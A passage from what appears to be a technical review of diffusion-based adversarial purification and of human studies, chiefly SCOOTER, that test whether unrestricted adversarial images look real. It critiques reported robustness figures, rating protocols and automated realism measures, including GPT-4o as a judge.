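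The theorem is stated as though the network's weights depended on the input. The weights are fixed and only the images fed to the network change, so the result is close to a restatement of what a gradient through the purifier does. It does show that we cannot simply assume that purification projects images onto the manifold when the attacker knows the purifier, but it does not show that the purified images lie off the manifold, which Kassis and colleagues did not measure. In the Gaussian example, an attack succeeds through a perfect purifier by moving along the manifold, so accuracy under attack could be low even if the projection worked.

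In *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024), a different group from those behind AdvDiffuser and DiffAttack, blame the classifier instead. They observed that the purifier did not turn attacked images into pictures of another class, but that some of the perturbation remained. Both accounts could be right if the purifier leaves or creates a pattern too faint to change the picture but strong enough to mislead the classifier. One could check by showing the purified images to people and to unrelated classifiers. If they all still recognised the original class, the fault would lie in a pattern specific to the attacked classifier, but if they also assigned the images to another class, the purifier would have changed the content.

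### Stronger purifiers in 2026

Nguyen and colleagues' NADD uses much more noise than DiffPure and corrects for the damage while denoising. The correction keeps the purified image inside a ring around the original, far enough away to escape the attack but still close enough to preserve the content. Under AutoAttack with a limit of 4/255, the method classified 44.23% of ImageNet images correctly, 2.07 percentage points above the previous best figure they cite. It took about one second per image.

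*Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) also suggests that the amount of noise is the main factor. On web shop pages, raising the noise level from 0.048 to 0.175 increased accuracy under attack from 33.3% to 75.0%, with little change in accuracy on clean pages. A defence that estimated a suitable noise level for each input reached only 56.7%, although such an estimate should help if the diffusion model could detect how far an input lay from the manifold. The attacker in this test did not know which defence was in use.

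Wesego and Rooshenas (2026), in *TARO*, respond to DiffBreak directly. Their purifier adjusts the image step by step towards a target computed from two denoised estimates, $u_{\text{fine}}$ at a low noise level and $u_{\text{coarse}}$ at a high one:

$$u_{\text{coarse}}+\gamma\,(u_{\text{fine}}-u_{\text{coarse}}).$$

The coarse estimate has lost more of the attack but also more of the detail, and $\gamma$ controls how much detail is restored. In a test with PGD at 8/255, the best $\gamma$ without further regularisation was 1.5, which places the target beyond the fine estimate. This is extrapolation, as in classifier-free guidance, so the target may lie off the manifold even when both estimates lie on it.

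Wesego and Rooshenas report that TARO reaches 90.10% accuracy against DiffBreak's smooth attack, compared with 0% for DiffPure, in a test with 64 images and three trials. They used a version of TARO with a second model, trained on adversarial examples to learn what perturbations look like. Their earlier method, which has such a model but uses only one noise level, reached 85.41%. Most of the improvement over DiffPure therefore doesn't depend on combining noise levels, and knowledge of typical attacks may account for much of it.

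In a stricter test, an AutoAttack evaluation that followed the entire purification process, TARO classified 71.09% of 128 images correctly without the perturbation model and 87.50% with it. Wesego and Rooshenas warn that faulty gradients can make purifiers that work by optimisation, such as theirs, look much more robust than they are. All these figures come from the developers of the defence, and earlier purifiers lost much of their reported robustness when others tested them.

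### Classifying with the diffusion model itself

Chen and colleagues avoid the separate classifier. They add noise to an image and have a diffusion model predict that noise once for each class label. The label that gives the most accurate prediction wins. If $\ell_y(x)$ is the average squared error for label $y$, weighted over the noise levels, then

$$p(y\mid x)=\frac{\exp(-\ell_y(x))}{\sum_k\exp(-\ell_k(x))}.$$

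The error $\ell_y$ approximates the negative log density of the image given the class, so it has the same role as the joint energy in JEM. The formula is only as accurate as this approximation.

This diffusion classifier got 93.55% of clean CIFAR-10 images right, but only 35.94% under attack at 8/255. Chen and colleagues then added a purifying step, which adjusts the image over five iterations to lower the prediction error, without using a class label or changing any pixel by more than 8/255. Accuracy under attack rose to 75.67%, and clean accuracy fell to 89.85%. JEM's accuracy under attack was 8.20% in the same tests.

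They also calculated that a diffusion model that is perfect on a finite collection of images, including the test images, would classify every attacked image correctly. Such a model assigns an attacked image to the class of the closest images in that collection, and one of those is the unaltered original. The 100% accuracy is therefore weak evidence of how a model would do on new images.

The 75.67% is also uncertain because it comes from an attack that used approximate gradients, since exact ones needed too much memory for five iterations. With one iteration, exact and approximate gradients gave nearly the same accuracy (69.53% and 69.92%), which is reassuring but leaves the approximation unchecked for five iterations.

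The same prediction error can test plausibility directly, without attacked images for training. One could measure it on clean photographs, set a threshold that most of them pass, and see how many attacked images fail. But an attacker who knows the test can deliberately lower the error. Chen and colleagues tried an attack designed both to lower the error and to cause a wrong label. Their classifier still got 77.54% right, so adding the first goal did not make the attack stronger. The test also has the weakness of density found with JEM, where a blank image scored as well as a typical photograph.

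Another approach, which takes less computation, is to train a small classifier on the internal features of a frozen diffusion model. *Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers* (Yagoda, Abu-Hussein and Giryes, 2025) found that such classifiers resist attacks better than an ordinary network but less well than the best adversarially trained ones. One of the paper's CIFAR-10 classifiers scored 49% under PGD and 5% under AutoAttack. Another scored 44% under APGD and 56% under AutoAttack. AutoAttack includes APGD, so the AutoAttack score should not be higher than the APGD score. Randomness or differences in the test set-up probably affected these results.

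### Reading a success rate after purification

In the idealised Gaussian case, if an attacked image survives purification, the attack's changes follow the manifold. With a real purifier, the image may survive for other reasons. The changes may be smooth enough to outlast a small amount of noise, the attack may have been designed to withstand denoising, as Diff-PGD was, or the picture may no longer show the intended class, which AdvDiff's results don't rule out.

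A classifier can misclassify a purified image even if nobody attacked it. Lorenz and colleagues list an accuracy of only 67.79% for DiffPure with ResNet-50 on clean ImageNet photographs. Roughly a third of unaltered images would therefore count as "surviving attacks" unless the researcher excluded them or also reported this rate.

An image that stops fooling the classifier after purification may still have been on the manifold. Purification redraws fine detail, and two breeds of dog may differ only in the texture of their coats. If a classifier misreads a real photograph because of such a detail, the purifier may replace that detail and remove the error, even though the photograph was on the manifold.

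Liu and Wei's experiment with fixed noise suggests a better measurement, which is to purify an attacked image and its original with the same random noise and compare the distance between them before and after. In their experiment, ordinary variation around a clean image shrank to about a quarter. If the difference made by an attack shrank much less, the diffusion model would be treating it as a natural kind of variation. The comparison doesn't use a classifier, so a change would not score better merely because it fools one network. The measurement would work only for attacks that start from a photograph, and it could still rate broad colour changes such as NCF's as too natural, because a low level of noise barely disturbs them.

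## SCOOTER: testing with people whether the images look real

NCF's recoloured photographs often fool classifiers, even after purification, but the annotators in Zhang and colleagues' study nearly always spotted them. FID can also miss flaws that people would notice, because it compares whole sets of images. If one image in twenty has a glaring flaw that moves a single feature by three standard deviations, this adds only about 0.06 to FID, compared with 9 if every image had the flaw.

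In July 2025, Fazlija and colleagues released SCOOTER, a procedure for asking people directly, together with the ratings they had collected for six attacks.

### Recruiting and screening the raters

*How Real Is Real?*, a 2024 protocol by Fazlija, Orlov and colleagues, describes an earlier plan for the study. Raters would have scored each image on a slider from −100 (certainly unmodified) to +100 (certainly modified), and each attack would have needed 690 raters to get about ten ratings per image. The final version uses a five-point scale and far fewer raters.

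Fazlija and colleagues recruited raters through Prolific, a website for paid studies, and offered £2.70 for about 18 minutes. They accepted only people who reported fluent English and normal colour vision, then tested their colour vision with five pictures of hidden digits. One mistake ended the session. Many of those who failed had overlooked the option "I don't see a digit", so this test partly measures attention. Raters then saw six pairs of photographs, each with one edited version, and had to find the edited one in at least five pairs. The researchers had made these edits by hand with an online photo editor so that the practice would not favour any attack. In the first study, 74 of 128 recruits completed everything.

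Each remaining rater saw 106 images one at a time: 50 real photographs, 50 attacked images and six attention checks. They rated whether each image was real or modified on a scale from "definitely modified" (−2) through "unsure" (0) to "definitely real" (+2). Excluding the attention checks, the 346 raters across six studies gave 34,600 ratings, half of them for real photographs.

The instructions listed typical signs of editing, such as odd colours and unusually sharp edges, and a leaderboard rewarded correct answers, so people who scroll past a picture without suspecting anything would probably notice less than these raters did. The strictness of the entry test seems to matter little. When the researchers added seven people who had found only four of the six edited photographs to the study of cAdv, another recolouring attack, the mean rating of its images changed only from −1.67 to −1.65.

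### The margin of 0.2 and the equivalence test

Let $\Delta=\mu_{\text{real}}-\mu_{\text{modified}}$ be the gap between the mean ratings of real and attacked images. An ordinary significance test asks whether $\Delta$ differs from zero, and a study with too few raters can easily fail to find a difference that exists. Fazlija and colleagues therefore put the burden of proof on the attack. It counts as imperceptible only if the data rule out a gap of 0.2 or more in either direction. This takes two one-sided tests, based on

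$$t_L=\frac{\hat\Delta+0.2}{\mathrm{SE}},\qquad t_U=\frac{\hat\Delta-0.2}{\mathrm{SE}},$$

where $\hat\Delta$ is the estimated gap and SE its standard error. The estimates come from a mixed-effects model, which allows for some raters being more suspicious than others and for each rater seeing different pictures. The attack passes if $t_L$ is significantly above zero and $t_U$ significantly below it. With a standard error of 0.06, for instance, the observed gap would have to be smaller than about 0.10.

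The margin comes from the first three studies. The researchers drew 50 million groups of 50 raters from each study and recorded how much the real photographs' mean rating varied. In the widest case, the group means ranged from 0.75 to 1.11 around an average of 0.92, which the researchers rounded to ±0.2. The margin therefore reflects how much the mean rating depends on the choice of raters. The resampling doesn't show whether a viewer would care about a gap of 0.2.

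### Ratings for each attack

Each attack tried to make an adversarially trained ResNet-50 misclassify 2,966 ImageNet photographs. Raters saw only the resulting images that the model misclassified.

| Attack | Method | Fooled the victim (%) | Mean rating, attacked | Mean rating, real | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemAdv | Colour | 14.2 | −1.06 | 0.92 | 1.98 |
| cAdv | Colour | 30.8 | −1.67 | 0.92 | 2.59 |
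| NCF | Colour | 92.2 | −1.69 | 1.03 | 2.72 |
| DiffAttack | Diffusion | 45.2 | −1.39 | 1.00 | 2.39 |
| AdvPP | Diffusion | 8.1 | −0.52 | 0.59 | 1.11 |
| ACA | Diffusion | 42.8 | −1.16 | 0.72 | 1.87 |

AdvPP is Zhang and colleagues' product attack with a diffusion prior. SCOOTER credits DiffAttack to Kang and colleagues, who used that name for their unrelated attack on purifiers, but the settings it lists are from Chen and colleagues' photo-editing attack.

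No attack came close to passing, and even AdvPP's gap is more than five times the margin. Fazlija and colleagues give no confidence intervals for the mean ratings, but their resampling implies 95% intervals of about ±0.1 for the colour attacks, after correcting for overlap between the resampled groups. The intervals for the diffusion attacks are probably a little wider, because each had 50 raters instead of 61 or 74.

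The diffusion attacks did better as a group, but SemAdv, the simplest attack, had a smaller gap than DiffAttack. SemAdv shifts the hue and saturation of the whole picture. DiffAttack tended to leave unnaturally smooth textures and damage written text. ACA in effect produced new pictures, with the main object drawn rather abstractly, while AdvPP sharpened edges and distorted backgrounds.

Participants also rated real photographs lower in the AdvPP and ACA studies, although the photographs came from the same collection as in the other studies. People trust real pictures less when the fakes are harder to spot. The gap between the ratings of real and attacked images is therefore a better measure than the rating of the attacked images alone. Participants took more than eight seconds per image in those two studies, compared with about six in the others.

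Fazlija and colleagues conclude that people can easily distinguish authentic images from those modified by unrestricted attacks. That seems right for five of the six attacks, but "easily" is too strong for AdvPP, whose images were rated on average halfway between "unsure" and "probably modified". None of the groups that developed the attacks seems to have published a reply.

They might object that the attacks targeted a robust classifier, which requires larger changes. The colour attacks looked more conspicuous here than in the papers that introduced them, as Fazlija and colleagues acknowledge. Another possible objection is that the attacks were rated on different photographs. AdvPP's rating is based only on the 241 photographs where it worked, which may have been the ones that needed the least change, while NCF worked on nearly all the photographs. Comparing only photographs on which every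 attack succeeded would be fairer.

Like Zhang and colleagues' study, SCOOTER has no condition in which the diffusion model regenerates a photograph without an attack. DiffAttack works at 224 by 224 pixels and AdvPP at 256 by 256, whereas the real photographs in the collection keep their original dimensions. Some of what the raters noticed may therefore come from resizing or from the diffusion model rather than from the changes made to fool the classifier.

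A seventh study tested GA-DMI-FSA, an attack that computes its changes on a group of other networks and looks for the smallest change that transfers. The attack fooled the victim with only 3.6% of the photographs. Its images scored −0.52, the same as AdvPP's, and the gap was 1.01.

In this study, the test was also too imprecise for any attack to pass. The two reported p-values, about 0.0000002 and 0.99985, are consistent only with a standard error of around 0.2. With that standard error, even a gap of exactly zero would give $t_L=1$, which is far from significant. The gap of 1.01 is still clear evidence that people noticed something, but a failed test would mean more if real photographs, entered as though they were an attack, had been shown to pass. The p-values for the first six studies are rounded too heavily for the same check.

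### Automated measures and GPT-4o

Fazlija and colleagues compared the ratings with several automated measures. One is a Fréchet distance, which works like FID but uses the features of DINOv2, a newer network. They also gave each image to GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, with much the same instructions as the human raters. The table is ordered from the smallest gap to the largest. The last column is derived from each attack's success rate.

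| Attack | Gap in people's ratings | Attacked images that GPT-4o rated as modified (%) | Fréchet distance (lower is better) | Approximate number of attacked images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPP | 1.11 | 29.5 | 1,865 | 240 |
| ACA | 1.87 | 61.4 | 793 | 1,270 |
| SemAdv | 1.98 | 89.1 | 1,329 | 420 |
| DiffAttack | 2.39 | 88.7 | 696 | 1,340 |
| cAdv | 2.59 | 90.2 | 548 | 910 |
| NCF | 2.72 | 94.7 | 147 | 2,730 |

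Ranking the attacks by Fréchet distance gives nearly the reverse of people's ranking. NCF scores best by a wide margin, and Fazlija and colleagues take the disagreement with people as strong evidence against relying on such measures.

But the distance also nearly follows the number of images. Like FID, it rises when there are fewer images. The 240 AdvPP images also cover far fewer subjects than the full collection, so they would differ from it even without an attack. The kernel distance, which depends less on sample size, ranks SemAdv and AdvPP first. It still ranks ACA and DiffAttack below NCF, so its ranking doesn't match people's either, but the near-perfect reversal is probably in large part an artefact.

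Comparing individual images avoids this problem. The researchers used 15 measures that compare an attacked image with its original, including LPIPS, and correlated each measure with the images' mean ratings. A rank correlation of 1 means that a measure and the ratings put the images in the same order, and 0 means that the two orders are unrelated. The most consistent measure, TOPIQ, reached 0.46 for SemAdv, 0.27 for DiffAttack, and between −0.06 and 0.14 for the other four attacks. Noisy ratings explain some of this weakness, since each rated NCF image had fewer than two ratings on average. But AdvPP images had about ten each, and TOPIQ's correlation for them was still only 0.10.

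Transfer to other networks is also only weakly related to how real an image looks. DiffAttack images that fooled more of the four additional networks tended to look slightly less real (correlation −0.16, 95% interval −0.21 to −0.10). For the other attacks, the correlation was within 0.08 of zero.

GPT-4o agreed with people better than the Fréchet distance did. It rated 96% of the real photographs as real and caught most images from four of the attacks. But it missed about 70% of the AdvPP images and gave them a positive average rating (0.50), whereas people gave them a negative one. GPT-4o can expose a conspicuous attack for about $5, compared with £215 for a full study. A good score from it would not show that people accept the images, though newer models may do better.

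### Single images, pairs and the pass mark

Zhang and colleagues showed annotators the original beside the attacked version, while SCOOTER showed raters one image at a time. With pairs, the target is for people to be right 50% of the time, as they would be by guessing. *AUV-Fusion* (2025), which tests attacks on product recommendations with 100 volunteers, uses this standard. Single images have no fixed target, because some people call nearly everything real and others nearly everything fake, so the attacked images have to be called real as often as the real ones are.

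In *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026), eight people judged single images as original or modified. They called clean photographs original 91.5% of the time and DiffAttack's images original 57.0% of the time, a gap of 34.5 percentage points. The paper gives 50% as the chance level, and comparing DiffAttack only with that figure would make its images seem to pass as real.

Pairs also make detection easier. Suppose that a viewer's impressions of how real the images look follow a normal distribution, and that attacked images lie $d$ standard deviations lower on average. An unbiased viewer is right with probability $\Phi(d/2)$ for a single image and $\Phi(d/\sqrt2)$ for a pair, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. At $d=1$, these probabilities are 69% and 76%. If the two images show the same scene, the viewer can compare details directly, which should help further.

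The formula also allows a rough check of SCOOTER against Zhang and colleagues' study. Across all six SCOOTER studies, the ratings had standard deviations of 1.17 for attacked images and 1.30 for real ones. With that spread, a gap of 1.11 means a random real photograph would look more real than a random AdvPP image about 74% of the time. Zhang and colleagues' annotators picked the altered image in 69% to 75% of pairs. The victim models and pairings differed, so the close match may be luck, but the two studies don't contradict each other.

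Small changes to the question can alter how a result should be interpreted. In *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025), 26 volunteers looked at pairs of faces and tried to identify the altered one, but could also answer that both were the same. At the smallest perturbation, they failed 65% of the time. Guessing at random among the three answers would fail 67% of the time, but someone who saw no difference and said so would be wrong every time. The perturbation could therefore have been anything from invisible to noticed in about a third of cases.

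*Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) describes a test in which ten people had to select the 20 most perturbed of 40 images. They were told that half the images were perturbed, but all 40 were, each by one of four attacks. The average selection rate therefore had to be 50%. The paper's own method had a rate of about 30%, which was lower than it would have been without a more conspicuous attack in the test, whose rate was 84%. The test can therefore only rank the attacks, not show that any of them is imperceptible.

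### Looking modified and losing the label

SCOOTER's raters never had to name what a picture showed. Their instructions were to count a greyscale photograph as modified, even though a dog in black and white is still a dog. Their ratings therefore don't show whether an image still fits its original label. This matters most for ACA, whose pictures often only vaguely resembled the originals.

Requiring that an image not look "modified" is also stricter than requiring that it not look "unlike ImageNet". When Fazlija and colleagues assembled their real photographs, they had to crop, replace or drop pictures in 553 of the 1,000 classes because of watermarks, filters, borders and similar faults. An attacked image with an odd colour cast might have fitted in among the pictures they removed.

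People can easily name the object in a heavily altered picture. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025), six participants sorted photographs covered with geometric patterns into ten classes and were right more than 93% of the time at every level of difficulty. The images are obviously altered, but they can still show a classifier's error because people recognize the objects in them.

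Two studies from 2026 improve the label question. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) adds a "Cannot tell" button to the list of classes, because a viewer who must choose one of ten classes will be right 10% of the time by chance, even when nothing is recognisable. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026), 60 participants chose a category and at the same time marked whether they were certain, hesitating or guessing. That could help with hybrids such as NatADiff's, where a hesitant "burger" means something different from a certain one. Neither procedure includes a realism rating.

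*T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) covers both questions, with 121 participants. Its attack, DiffSign, aims to produce images that a recognition system detects as a stop sign but people do not. Participants took DiffSign's images for a normal sign 21% of the time, compared with 68% for a rival attack that included the word "STOP". They also judged whether the images would look inconspicuous in everyday settings. DiffSign did best among the attacks that people did not mistake for the real sign, partly because it used motifs such as pandas that looked like street art. SCOOTER's raters might well have marked the same pictures as modified.
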